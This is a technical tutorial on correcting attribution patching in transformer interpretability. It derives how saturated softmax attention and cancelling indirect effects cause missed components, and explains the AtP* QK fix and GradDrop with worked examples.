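# Correcting attribution patching for saturated attention: softmax recomputation and gradient dropping compared with integrated gradients

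## What attribution patching estimates and why saturated attention defeats it

Attribution patching estimates how much each internal part of a language model contributes to a particular behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. The method is fast because one gradient calculation scores every part of the model at once. The scores are approximations, though, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP\** that the method can rate an important part as almost irrelevant, especially inside the attention mechanism.

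### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its result to. The vector at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. The model converts the final vector into logits, one number for each possible next token.

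Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP block, which works on one position at a time. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream at its position and passes it through a nonlinear function. Heads are more complicated. In the standard equations, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, divided by a constant, gives a score $s_j$. A function called the softmax turns the scores for one query into attention weights that sum to 1:

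$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights and writes the result to the residual stream.

A node is one such component, often at one token position, such as a neuron at position 7 or one head's key at position 3. An edge is the direct connection from one node to a later one. A node's activation is the number or vector it produces on a given prompt.

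### Activation patching

The direct way to learn whether a node matters is to change its activation and observe the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". We run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. We then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace one activation with the saved one and recompute everything after it. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", the node carried information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so patching a node that deals only with those shared facts has no effect.

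The prompt that shows the behaviour is the clean prompt. The matched prompt that supplies the replacement activations is the corrupted prompt (Kramár and colleagues call it the noise prompt). Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the model and $\mathcal{L}$ for the metric, a single number computed from the output, such as the negative log probability of the right next token. The effect of patching node $n$ on one prompt pair is then

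$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{corr}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

where the "do" means that the clean run proceeds as usual except that $n$ takes its corrupted value. Over a set of prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues average $I(n)$ and take the absolute value as the node's importance.

Patching can also go the other way, from the clean run into the corrupted one. This tests whether a node is enough to restore the behaviour, whereas patching from corrupted into clean tests whether the behaviour needs the node. The results can differ, for example when either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone. Corrupting one head then changes nothing, but restoring one brings the behaviour back.

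Researchers judge attribution patching by how well it matches $I(n)$, but $I(n)$ doesn't always capture a component's full contribution. When a patch disables a head, backup heads in later layers sometimes take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so patching showed only 30% of it. Effects also don't behave like shares of a total. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) patched the adjective and verb positions together at layer 14 of Pythia-410m, a small open model, on a sentiment task. The output moved by 120.3% of the change that swapping the whole input produces. From here on, "true effect" means only $I(n)$.

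The practical problem is that every node needs its own forward pass (one ordinary run of the model). In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculates that patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Patching neurons would take far more, since Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

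### The first-order estimate

Nanda's motive was to replace all those runs with one calculation. Suppose that everything in the clean run stays as it is except the activation of node $n$. The metric is then a function $f$ of that activation alone. Let $a$ be the clean activation and $\delta = n(x^{\text{corr}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})$ the change that the patch makes. Taylor's theorem expands the true effect as

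$$f(a+\delta) - f(a) = \nabla f(a)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

Here $\nabla f(a)$ is the gradient, the local slope of the metric at the clean activation, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the slope itself changes. Attribution patching (AtP) keeps the first term and drops the rest:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{corr}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^\top \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\right|_{n = n(x^{\text{clean}})}$$

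For a single number, this is distance times slope. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the error as the curvature term plus a remainder whose bound grows with the cube of the patch size. The estimate is therefore safe for small patches on gently curving functions, but may not be for large patches.

Attribution patching is fast because backpropagation computes the slope of the metric with respect to every activation in one backward pass. Scoring all nodes takes two forward passes (one per prompt, to collect the activations) and one backward pass, followed by a multiplication and a sum for each node. Nanda counts a backward pass as roughly two forward passes, so the total is about four. Compared with the 120,000 passes for GPT-2 XL, this is a 30,000-fold speed-up.

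The estimate can also be computed in two directions. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives one version that uses the gradient from the clean run and another that uses the gradient from the corrupted run. The two can disagree because the metric's curve can be steep at one end of the patch and flat at the other.

The accuracy of the approximation depends a good deal on what one patches and in which model. On GPT-2 Small, with prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", Nanda found it close for the outputs, queries, keys and values of heads, but bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored edges instead of nodes. Their estimates matched the true effects only weakly on a task of completing Python docstrings ($R^2$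 = 0.27). Yet across three tasks their ranking of edges recovered known circuits better overall than ACDC, a much slower search that uses real patching, so rough estimates can still give a useful ranking. However, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between estimated and true effects in π0.5, a robot-control model (r = 0.089).

Syed and colleagues also describe a case in which the estimate fails completely. Suppose the metric is the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched output distribution has moved from the unpatched one. It is zero on the clean run and can never be negative, so the clean run is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. Attribution patching then gives every node a score of zero, whatever the node does. A different metric fixes this, but attention can also make gradients vanish inside the model,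 where changing the metric doesn't help.

### What saturation does to the slope

Suppose a patch changes one key and nothing else. For a given query only one score, $s$, moves, and the exponentials of the other scores add up to a constant $R$. The weight on the patched token is

$$p = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + R} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - \log R)}}$$

This is a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Rearranging gives $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s - \log R$. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the weight, and since $\log R$ stays constant, a change in the score shifts the log-odds by exactly the same amount. The weight itself responds at the rate

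$$\frac{dp}{ds} = p(1-p)$$

which peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is one half and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. An attention weight that close to either end is saturated: small changes in its score barely move it.

Suppose a query gives one token log-odds of 5, and hence an attention weight of 0.9933. The patch replaces that token's key and lowers its score by 10, and the metric is the token's weight. The log-odds fall from 5 to −5 and the weight falls to 0.0067, so the true change is −0.987. Attribution patching multiplies the slope at the starting point, 0.9933 × 0.0067 or about 0.0066, by −10. This gives an estimate of −0.066, which is about 15 times too small. The score is a dot product and therefore exactly linear in the key, so the whole error comes from the softmax.

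Saturation alone doesn't do this. The patch also has to be large enough to carry the weight out of the flat region, as a few variations on the same example show:

| Starting log-odds | Starting weight | Shift in score | True change | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9933 | −1 | −0.011 | −0.007 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | −10 | −0.987 | −0.066 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | +10 | +0.987 | +0.066 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −10 | −0.500 | −2.5 |

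With a shift of −1, the estimate is too small by a factor of less than two, and the true change is tiny anyway. The row that starts from −5 shows the same patch in reverse. Both ends of this patch lie in flat regions, so taking the gradient from the other prompt fails just as badly. When attention starts evenly split, the estimate is five times too large.

Patching a query is more complicated because it changes every score at once. The general derivative of the softmax, which *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses, covers that case. The slope of weight $k$ with respect to score $j$ is $p_j(1-p_j)$ when $j = k$ and $-p_j p_k$ otherwise. If one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, all these slopes are close to zero, so saturation affects queries as it does keys.

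There is good evidence that this happens in real models. Kramár and colleagues compared true and estimated ranks of attention nodes in Pythia-12B, using a prompt about Barcelona and Spain and a matched one about Beijing and China. Many nodes with large true effects had estimated ranks that were far too low, notably queries and keys. Patching many of those queries and keys changed at least one attention weight by a large amount, as expected if saturation is the cause. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also cites work from the same year that describes the easily saturated softmax gradient as a major reason gradient-based attribution fails in language models.

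Other nonlinear functions, including those in MLP neurons, also have flat regions. Kramár and colleagues reduce that problem by patching a neuron after its nonlinear function, so the estimate doesn't depend on that function's slope. This doesn't work for queries and keys, because the softmax comes after them. Their correction therefore computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps that follow. Integrated gradients is a more general remedy that averages slopes along the path between the two activations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) applies it to a one-variable function that changes by 0.993 although its slope at the endpoint is only 0.034, a mismatch similar to the one in the attention example.

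### Effects that nearly cancel

Attribution patching can also miss a node when no nearby attention is saturated. A node's total effect is $I(n) = I^{\text{direct}}(n) + I^{\text{indirect}}(n)$, where the direct effect travels along the residual stream to the output without passing through any later layer, and the indirect effect passes through later layers. The two often have opposite signs when later heads compensate for a patched one. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which is ten times too small, and the node falls far down the ranking.

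### Why a missed node costs more than a false alarm

Nanda and Kramár et al. both use the scores only to decide which nodes to test. They rank the nodes by the size of the estimate, then run real activation patching on the highest-ranked ones, a step Kramár et al. call verification. This step corrects overestimates with little extra compute. The node that starts from an even split in the table above would rank too high, but one extra forward pass would reveal its real effect.

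A false negative, a node with a large true effect that the estimate ranks as unimportant, is much harder to correct. The key with a true effect of −0.987 and an estimate of −0.066 ranks below any node that behaves linearly and has an effect of 0.07. If thousands of such nodes rank above it, a researcher verifying nodes in rank order has to patch all of them before reaching the key, with no indication from the scores that they should keep going. The only sure way to find every false negative is to patch every node, which attribution patching was supposed to avoid.

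The asymmetry holds only for someone who verifies the ranking. Anyone who treats the ranking as the result will carry its false positives into their conclusions as well.

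## Recomputing the softmax for queries and keys

The softmax caused all of the error in the earlier key example, and it takes little compute to run, so there is little reason to approximate it. Kramár and colleagues recompute it with the patched query or key to get the exact change in the attention weights, and use the gradient only for the later steps. They call this the QK fix, after the usual letters for queries and keys. Values and head outputs keep their ordinary scores, because neither passes through that head's own softmax.

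### What to save from each run

The QK fix uses the same two forward passes and one backward pass as plain attribution patching, but we have to save more intermediate values. We save every head's queries and keys from both runs, plus its attention scores and weights from the clean run. The backward pass on the clean run gives the gradient of the metric with respect to each attention weight, as if that weight could change independently of the others.

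For one query, let $p_j$ be the clean weight on token $j$, $v_j$ the value vector there, and $o$ the head's output. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, write the slope as

$$g_j = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_j} = \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o}\right)^{\top} v_j$$

Extra weight on token $j$ adds more of $v_j$ to the head's output, and $g_j$ is the first-order effect of that addition on the metric. Fast attention code often doesn't store the full matrix of attention weights, but a researcher can still use the formula to compute $g_j$ from the value vectors and the gradient on the head's output.

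### Queries

A patched query changes every score at its own position and none anywhere else, so each query needs just one new row of weights:

1. Take the dot product of the corrupted query with each clean key that its position can attend to, and scale the results as the model does.
2. Apply the softmax to get the patched weights $p'_j$.
3. Subtract the clean weights, multiply each difference by its slope, and add up the results.

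$$\hat{I}^{Q}(n) = \sum_j (p'_j - p_j)\, g_j$$

The keys stay clean because the true intervention replaces only one query. The formula is ordinary attribution patching with the attention weights as the nodes. Doing this for all the queries takes about as much compute as the model's own attention.

Suppose a clean query puts weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on three tokens, and the corrupted query, with the same keys, puts 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 on them. Suppose also that the slopes are 2, −1 and 0. The first weight falls by 0.97 and the second rises by the same amount, so the corrected estimate is −0.97 × 2 + 0.97 × (−1) = −2.91. Plain attribution patching gives −0.36, about an eighth of that, because the clean query's attention is saturated.

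### Keys

Keys are more awkward because every later position can read them. Patching the key at position $t$ changes one score in the row of each query from $t$ onwards, and each of those rows then needs a new softmax. Let $p_{ij}$ be the clean weight that query $i$ puts on token $j$, $p^{(t)}_{ij}$ the same weight after the patch to key $t$, and $g_{ij}$ the slope. The corrected estimate adds up the effects over all the queries:

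$$\hat{I}^{K}(n_t) = \sum_{i \ge t} \sum_j \big(p^{(t)}_{ij} - p_{ij}\big)\, g_{ij}$$

Correcting each query separately matters because saturation at one query can give a key's total estimate the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. Suppose two later queries read the same key. For the first, the weight on the key has log-odds of 5, the patch lowers the key's score by 10, and each unit of weight that moves to the other tokens lowers the metric by 1. The true contribution is −0.987 and the gradient estimate is −0.066, as before. The second query splits its attention evenly between the key and the other tokens, the patch lowers the key's score by 1, and each unit of weight that moves off the key raises the metric by 1. The true contribution is +0.231, close to the gradient estimate of +0.25. Plain attribution patching adds the two estimates to get +0.18, but the correct total is −0.76.

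Computing the formula directly is slow because the number of operations grows as $T^3$ for a prompt of $T$ tokens. There are $T$ keys to patch, up to $T$ queries that attend to each key, and up to $T$ weights in each query's row. A 1,024-token prompt requires computing on the order of a billion weights per head, compared with about a million in the original attention grid.

### Getting from T³ to T²

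Kramár and colleagues avoid most of this work by using the fact that a patched key changes only one score per row. Take a single query and drop its index. For any two tokens $j$ and $k$ other than $t$, the ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{p_j}{p_k} = e^{s_j - s_k}$$

and the patch changes neither score. The other weights therefore keep their proportions to one another. If the patched token gains weight, the rest shrink by a common factor to make room for it, and if it loses weight, they grow by a common factor.

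The weights other than $p_t$ add up to $1 - p_t$ before the patch and $1 - p'_t$ after it, so the common factor is $(1-p'_t)/(1-p_t)$. For $j \neq t$ the change is

$$p'_j - p_j = p_j\left(\frac{1-p'_t}{1-p_t} - 1\right) = -\,p_j\,\frac{p'_t - p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Now define the multiplier

$$\lambda_t = \frac{p'_t - p_t}{1 - p_t}$$

(Kramár and colleagues write it as $s_t$, which is easy to confuse with a score.) The change at token $t$ itself is $\lambda_t(1-p_t)$. Both cases fit in one vector equation:

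$$p' - p = \lambda_t\,\big(\text{onehot}(t) - p\big)$$

where $\text{onehot}(t)$ is 1 at position $t$ and 0 everywhere else.

Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the patch raises the third to 0.4. The first two must now sum to 0.6 and keep their 2:1 ratio, so they become 0.4 and 0.2. The formula gives $\lambda_t$ = 0.3/0.9 = 1/3, and a third of (−0.6, −0.3, 0.9) is (−0.2, −0.1, 0.3), which matches the change in the weights.

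We still need $p'_t$, and the shifted log-odds supply it without another softmax:

$$p'_t = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} + \Delta s_t\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\Delta s_t$ is the change in the score. One matrix multiplication of the clean queries with the corrupted keys gives all the patched scores for a head at once. In the three-token example, the third token's score has to rise by log 6, or about 1.79, to take its weight from 0.1 to 0.4.

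The last step is to multiply the change in the weights by the slopes:

$$r_t = (p' - p)^\top g = \lambda_t\,(g_t - b), \qquad b = p^\top g$$

$b$ is the average slope under the clean attention weights. It doesn't depend on which key we patch, so we compute it once per query. Each key then needs only a few more operations per query, and we sum $r_t$ over the queries to get the key's estimate. The work is proportional to $T$ for one query and $T^2$ for a head, and the whole key correction takes no more compute than the model's own attention. The query and key corrections together take less compute than two forward passes.

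In the running example, the metric is the patched token's own weight, so $g_t = 1$ and the other slopes are 0. That makes $b$ = 0.9933 and $g_t - b$ = 0.0067. Patching moves the log-odds from 5 to −5 and the weight from 0.9933 to 0.0067, so $\lambda_t$ = −0.9866/0.0067, or −147.4 with unrounded values. Multiplying $\lambda_t$ by $g_t - b$ gives −0.987, the true effect. The estimate is exact here because the metric is linear in the weight, so there is nothing left to approximate after the softmax.

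Recomputing the softmax also corrects overestimates. Starting from an even split, a shift of −10 gives $\lambda_t$ ≈ −1 and $g_t - b$ = 0.5, so the estimate is −0.5, whereas the plain gradient gave −2.5. This avoids verifying some nodes that the plain gradient ranked too high.

### How the formula compares with the ordinary gradient

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives the ordinary gradient for a key, which is also a sum over queries. Multiplied by the change in the key, each query's term becomes

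$$p_t\,(g_t - b)\,\Delta s_t$$

The QK fix keeps the bracket and replaces $p_t\,\Delta s_t$ with $\lambda_t$. In the running example, this changes −9.93 to −147.4, which accounts for the missing factor of 15. For a small patch the two terms are almost equal, so a researcher can test an implementation by shrinking the patch and checking that the corrected and ordinary estimates converge.

There is a more intuitive way to write the corrected term. Let $\bar{g}$ be the average slope over the other tokens, in proportion to their attention weights. Then $g_t - b = (1-p_t)(g_t - \bar{g})$, and

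$$r_t = (p'_t - p_t)\,(g_t - \bar{g})$$

The estimate is the amount of attention weight that moves, times the difference in slope between the token it leaves and the tokens it goes to. Since a weight can't change by more than 1, the estimate for one query can't exceed the gap between its largest and smallest slopes. The ordinary gradient estimate has no such limit because it grows in proportion to the score change.

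AtP\* accounts for the softmax's normalisation, the step that makes the weights add up to 1, although Edin and colleagues describe it as ignoring this step. The $-p$ in the vector equation performs the normalisation by taking weight from the other tokens when the patched token gains some. If weight moves between tokens with equal slopes, $r_t$ is zero, and so, to first order, is the true effect of patching that one key. Edin and colleagues argue that a key with such a redundant partner can still matter, but that is an objection to patching nodes one at a time rather than to this estimate.

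### Numerical safeguards

The formula is numerically unstable for saturated weights because $\lambda_t$ divides by $1 - p_t$, which is close to zero for them. In 32-bit arithmetic, a weight with log-odds above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, and the division fails. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, this happens at log-odds above about 6.

Algorithm 4, Kramár and colleagues' pseudocode for the key correction, therefore works with logarithms for as long as possible. It first subtracts the largest score from every score, so that no exponential overflows, and computes the log of each weight. It then uses these logs to compute the log-odds $d_t$ as $\log p_t - \log(1-p_t)$.

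The subtraction $1 - p_t$ is inaccurate when the weight $p_t$ is close to 1. Only one weight in a row can be above a half, so the algorithm handles the top-scoring token separately. It avoids the subtraction by computing that token's log-odds directly from the scores, as its score minus the log of the summed exponentials of the other scores.

The next step adds the score change to the log-odds and takes the log of the sigmoid, which gives the log of the patched weight. Let $\Delta\ell_t$ be the patched log weight minus the clean one. Then

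$$\lambda_t = e^{d_t}\,(e^{\Delta\ell_t} - 1)$$

Computed in this form, it can overflow even when the answer is modest. Suppose the clean log weight is −200 and the patched weight is close to 1. Then $e^{\Delta\ell_t}$ is about $e^{200}$, far beyond the 32-bit limit of roughly $e^{88}$, although $\lambda_t$ itself is close to 1. So the algorithm uses one of two equivalent forms, depending on which way the weight moves:

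$$\lambda_t = \begin{cases} e^{\,d_t + \Delta\ell_t + \log(1 - e^{-\Delta\ell_t})} & \text{if the weight rises} \\[4pt] -\,e^{\,d_t + \log(1 - e^{\Delta\ell_t})} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In both, large exponents cancel before the computer takes the exponential.

The algorithm protects $\lambda_t$ but still computes $g_t - b$ by plain subtraction, which can round to 0. In the running example, with log-odds of 20 and a score shift of −40, the true change is almost exactly −1. But in 32-bit arithmetic the clean weight rounds to 1, so $b$ rounds to 1 and $g_t - b$ is 0. Multiplying by a huge $\lambda_t$ still gives 0, so the most saturated key gets no score. The form $(p'_t - p_t)(g_t - \bar{g})$ avoids this problem, provided the code computes $\bar{g}$ from the other tokens' scores alone. Only the top-scoring token in each row needs this treatment.

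A slow version of the key correction, which recomputes each row's softmax in full, is useful for checking the fast version on short prompts. The two should give the same numbers, so any disagreement points to a bug or a loss of precision. In *atp_star*, a PyTorch implementation of the method, the GitHub user koayon lists the QK fix and the fast key algorithm as separate tasks.

### When several heads share keys

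The derivation so far assumes each head has its own keys, but many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, keeps one key per group at each position and copies it to the query heads only when computing the scores, according to its documentation page *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention*.

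Patching a shared key therefore changes the attention of every head in the group. The corrected estimate must sum $r_t$ over the group's heads as well as over the queries. The absolute value must come after this sum, because the heads can change the metric in opposite directions.

A researcher may instead want to know what the key does for one head. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this with real patches in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, in which four query heads share each set of keys. They recomputed one head's scores using its unpatched query and the keys from another image, and left the other three heads unchanged. When they did this for eight selected heads at once, the model's answer followed the other image's layout in 83.1% of cases.

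Patching a key shared by four query heads and patching the key for only one of those heads are different interventions with different true effects. To first order, the four single-head estimates add up to the shared-key estimate, but the four true effects needn't add up to the true effect of patching the shared key, since later layers respond to all four changes together. The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* returns one key per group, or one per query head if the option `ungroup_grouped_query_attention` is on. Verification has to use the same setting as the estimate, or it will compare the estimate with the effect of a different intervention.

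The recomputation also depends on when the code saves the queries and keys. Many models rotate these vectors by an angle that depends on their position, and some normalise them first. Gandikota and colleagues replace the query after both steps, and their two prompts line up token by token, so the saved query already encodes the right position. Code that saves the vectors earlier must apply both steps before recomputing the scores.

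### How much it helped in Pythia-12B

The most direct evidence for the QK fix is the rank comparison on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. Kramár and colleagues ran the comparison with plain attribution patching, with the QK fix, and with both the QK fix and GradDrop, their separate correction for effects that cancel.

The QK fix removed many of the plain method's false negatives among queries and keys. GradDrop removed some more, but Kramár and colleagues attribute most of the improvement on this prompt to the QK fix. This fits the saturation explanation well, since the fix changes only how the estimate handles the softmax.

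This result comes from one prompt pair in one model, and Kramár and colleagues chose the pair because they expected it to involve fairly few components. The plots compare only ranks. The paper doesn't report how close the estimated sizes are to the true ones, because its procedure measures the top nodes directly. Its recall tests cover more prompts and model sizes.

### What the fix leaves linear

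For a patched query or key, the QK fix computes the change in that head's output exactly, because it recomputes the attention weights exactly and the value vectors they multiply haven't changed. It still uses a first-order estimate for everything downstream, including the later layers' attention, MLP blocks and normalisation, as well as the metric itself. Zhang and Wang attribute most of attribution patching's error to this downstream estimate.

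The more serious limit is that the QK fix corrects the estimates for a saturated head's queries and keys, but not for the earlier nodes that feed into them. Suppose an MLP neuron in an early layer helps build one of these keys, and patching the neuron lowers the key's attention score by 10, just as patching the key did. The true effect is again −0.987. But ordinary backpropagation estimates the neuron's effect by multiplying by the near-zero slope of the head's softmax, so the estimate is −0.066.

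This also applies to earlier queries and keys. The fix recomputes their own softmax, but if their effect reaches the output through a second saturated head, the slopes $g_j$ used for them are already too small. A corrected ranking can therefore put a key near the top while the neurons and heads that produced it stay near the bottom. Their low rank does not show that they are unimportant to the key.

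Putting a better slope into the backward pass can't repair this exactly. Backpropagation gives all earlier nodes the same slope at a given softmax, but the right slope depends on how far each node moves the score. In the running example, a shift of −10 changes the weight by 0.099 per unit of score and a shift of −1 changes it by 0.011 per unit, a ninefold difference. Early nodes are harder to correct for because each one can affect many scores in many heads at once. Edin and colleagues point out that the number of paths from an early change to the later attention scores grows exponentially with depth.

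### Extending the idea to edges and MLP neurons

Scoring edges avoids part of the problem, because an edge ends at a particular query or key and we know which attention scores it changes. Kramár and colleagues describe how to carry an earlier node's change along the residual stream to the key, compute the shift in each query's attention score, and then apply the same exact correction. The edge from the neuron to the saturated key would now get an attribution near −0.987, as long as the steps before the attention score are close to linear. This takes more compute, especially on long prompts. The correction is also exact for only one softmax per edge, so a route through two saturated heads is still approximated poorly at the second one.

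They propose a similar correction for MLP neurons. Measuring a neuron after its nonlinear function doesn't help with an edge that ends at the neuron, because the change arrives at the input and has to pass through the function. The correction has three steps:

1. Estimate the change in the neuron's input with a linear approximation.
2. Compute the nonlinear function exactly at the old and new inputs.
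3. Multiply the change in the neuron's output by the gradient on that output.

GELU, a function common in language models, shows how much this can matter. It is nearly flat for large negative inputs and close to a straight line for large positive ones. If an edge raises a neuron's input from −3 to 2, recomputing GELU gives the actual rise in output, 1.96. The ordinary estimate multiplies the slope at −3, about −0.012, by the change in input and gives −0.06, which is far too small and has the wrong sign.

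This correction needs no extra multiplications in the compute-heavy part of the calculation for edges into single neurons, but it does need them when a whole MLP layer counts as one node. Kramár and colleagues calculate how much compute both edge corrections need but don't test their accuracy, so the evidence from Pythia-12B supports only the version that scores queries and keys as nodes.

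## Dropping gradient paths to reveal cancelled effects

The QK fix still relies on the gradient for every step after the softmax. Even when each part of that gradient is nearly right, the total can be close to zero because a node's effects along different routes through the model nearly cancel. Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the estimate with a different layer's gradient removed each time, so that the opposing routes don't cancel in every estimate.

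### How a small error erases an estimate

Take the earlier node with a direct effect of 1.0, an indirect effect of −0.9 and a true total of 0.1. If the gradient gets the direct effect exactly right but overstates the indirect effect by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the error in the total, relative to the true total, is

$$\varepsilon \,\frac{I^{\text{indirect}}}{I^{\text{direct}} + I^{\text{indirect}}}$$

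The fraction is −0.9/0.1 = −9, so a 1% error in the indirect effect becomes a 9% error in the total. An 11% error puts the indirect effect at −1.0 and reduces the estimated total to zero. If the two effects had the same sign, an error of that size would change the total by only about 5%.

Kramár and colleagues describe cancellation as a fault unrelated to saturation. A saturated softmax gives a slope that is wrong by a large factor (15 in the running example), whether or not any other effect opposes the node's. With cancellation, every slope can be accurate to within about 10%, and the estimate goes wrong because numbers of opposite sign are added. The small slope errors can come from the softmax of a later head or the GELU function in an MLP block, and neither has to be saturated.

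Neither correction replaces the other. The QK fix doesn't change the estimate for an MLP neuron. GradDrop can't correct the estimate for a key whose attention is saturated, because every path from that key to the output starts with the same softmax. The softmax's near-zero slope therefore multiplies the gradient along every path, and dropping later layers doesn't change this.

Cancelled nodes are also hard to spot from their relative error. Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score that divides the estimated curvature error by the size of the attribution patching estimate. When the estimate is close to zero, the score can be very large even if the error is trivial, so it doesn't separate cancelled nodes from unimportant ones. For nodes with near-zero estimates, they recommend bounds on the absolute error instead.

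### The gradient as a sum over paths

A change in the residual stream can pass a layer in two ways. It can continue along the stream untouched, or it can enter the layer and alter what the layer adds. Write $G_\ell$ for the slopes of layer $\ell$'s output with respect to its input. To first order, the layer multiplies the change by $1 + G_\ell$, where 1 stands for the identity matrix. For a node followed by two layers, A and B, the product is

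$$(1 + G_B)(1 + G_A) = 1 + G_A + G_B + G_B G_A$$

The four terms are the direct path, the path through A alone, the path through B alone, and the path through A and then B. Each extra layer doubles the number of paths.

Kramár and colleagues label each path by the set $s$ of later layers that it goes through. The attribution patching estimate is then a sum over $\mathcal{S}$, the collection of all such sets:

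$$\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \hat{I}^{\,s}(n)$$

The empty set is the direct path. Dropping layer $\ell$ means setting $G_\ell$ to zero during the backward pass. In code, we treat the layer's contribution to the residual stream as a constant at every token position, and leave the forward pass alone. Every path through that layer vanishes, which leaves

$$\hat{I}_{\ell}(n) = \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S},\; \ell \notin s} \hat{I}^{\,s}(n)$$

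Dropping A in the two-layer case removes $G_A$ and $G_B G_A$ and keeps the other two terms. Dropping a layer before the node changes nothing, because every path from the node runs forward. Dropping the node's own layer removes every path, because the node can only reach the residual stream through that layer's output.

GradDrop does this for each of the model's $L$ layers and combines the absolute values:

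$$\hat{c}_{\text{GD}}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_{\ell}(n)\big|$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because the term for the node's own layer is always zero. A node whose only effect is a direct effect of 1.0 contributes 1.0 to each of the remaining $L-1$ terms, so GradDrop returns 1.0. Dividing by $L$ would give slightly less than 1.0.

### A twelve-layer example

Take the node above, with a direct effect of 1.0 and an estimated indirect effect of −1.0, in a model with 12 layers. Suppose the whole indirect effect goes through one later layer. The 12 estimates are:

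| Dropped layer | Remaining estimate |
|---|---|
| The node's own layer | 0 |
| The layer that carries the indirect effect | 1.0 |
| Each of the other ten layers | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 |

The sum is 1.0, so GradDrop gives 1/11, or about 0.09. Plain attribution patching gives 0, and the true effect is 0.1.

The close match with the true effect is a coincidence. GradDrop uses only the estimated paths, so it would also give 0.09 if the true total were 0.01, or if the later layer really did cancel the node completely. In a model with 36 layers, such as Pythia-12B, the same node would get 1/35, or about 0.03. GradDrop is useful here because it moves the node off the bottom of the ranking, so a researcher is more likely to reach it during verification. Verification will also reveal the nodes whose effects really do cancel.

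### What the method guarantees

Kramár and colleagues set three requirements for the new score. It shouldn't be much smaller than the plain estimate, because that would create new false negatives. It shouldn't usually be much larger, because false positives slow down verification. But the score should be much larger for a node affected by cancellation.

They support the first requirement with a proof that depends on an assumption. Let $k$ be the number of later layers that affect the node's estimate. Dropping any other layer, apart from the node's own, leaves the estimate unchanged, so

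$$\hat{c}_{\text{GD}}(n) \;\ge\; \frac{L-k-1}{L-1}\,\big|\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n)\big|$$

With 12 layers and $k = 1$, the score is at least 10/11 of the plain estimate. But for a first-layer node that acts through all 11 later layers, this lower bound is zero. Kramár and colleagues assume that most nodes depend on few layers, and cite earlier research on residual networks in support.

For the second requirement they prove an upper limit:

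$$\hat{c}_{\text{GD}}(n) \;\le\; \frac{L-k-1}{L-1}\,\big|\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n)\big| + \frac{k}{L-1}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}}\big|\hat{I}^{\,s}(n)\big|$$

With 12 layers and $k = 1$, GradDrop can triple a node's score only if the absolute values of its path effects sum to at least 23 times the net estimate. With $k = 6$, the threshold falls to about 4.7 times. They judge that so much cancellation is rare, but this doesn't follow from the limit.

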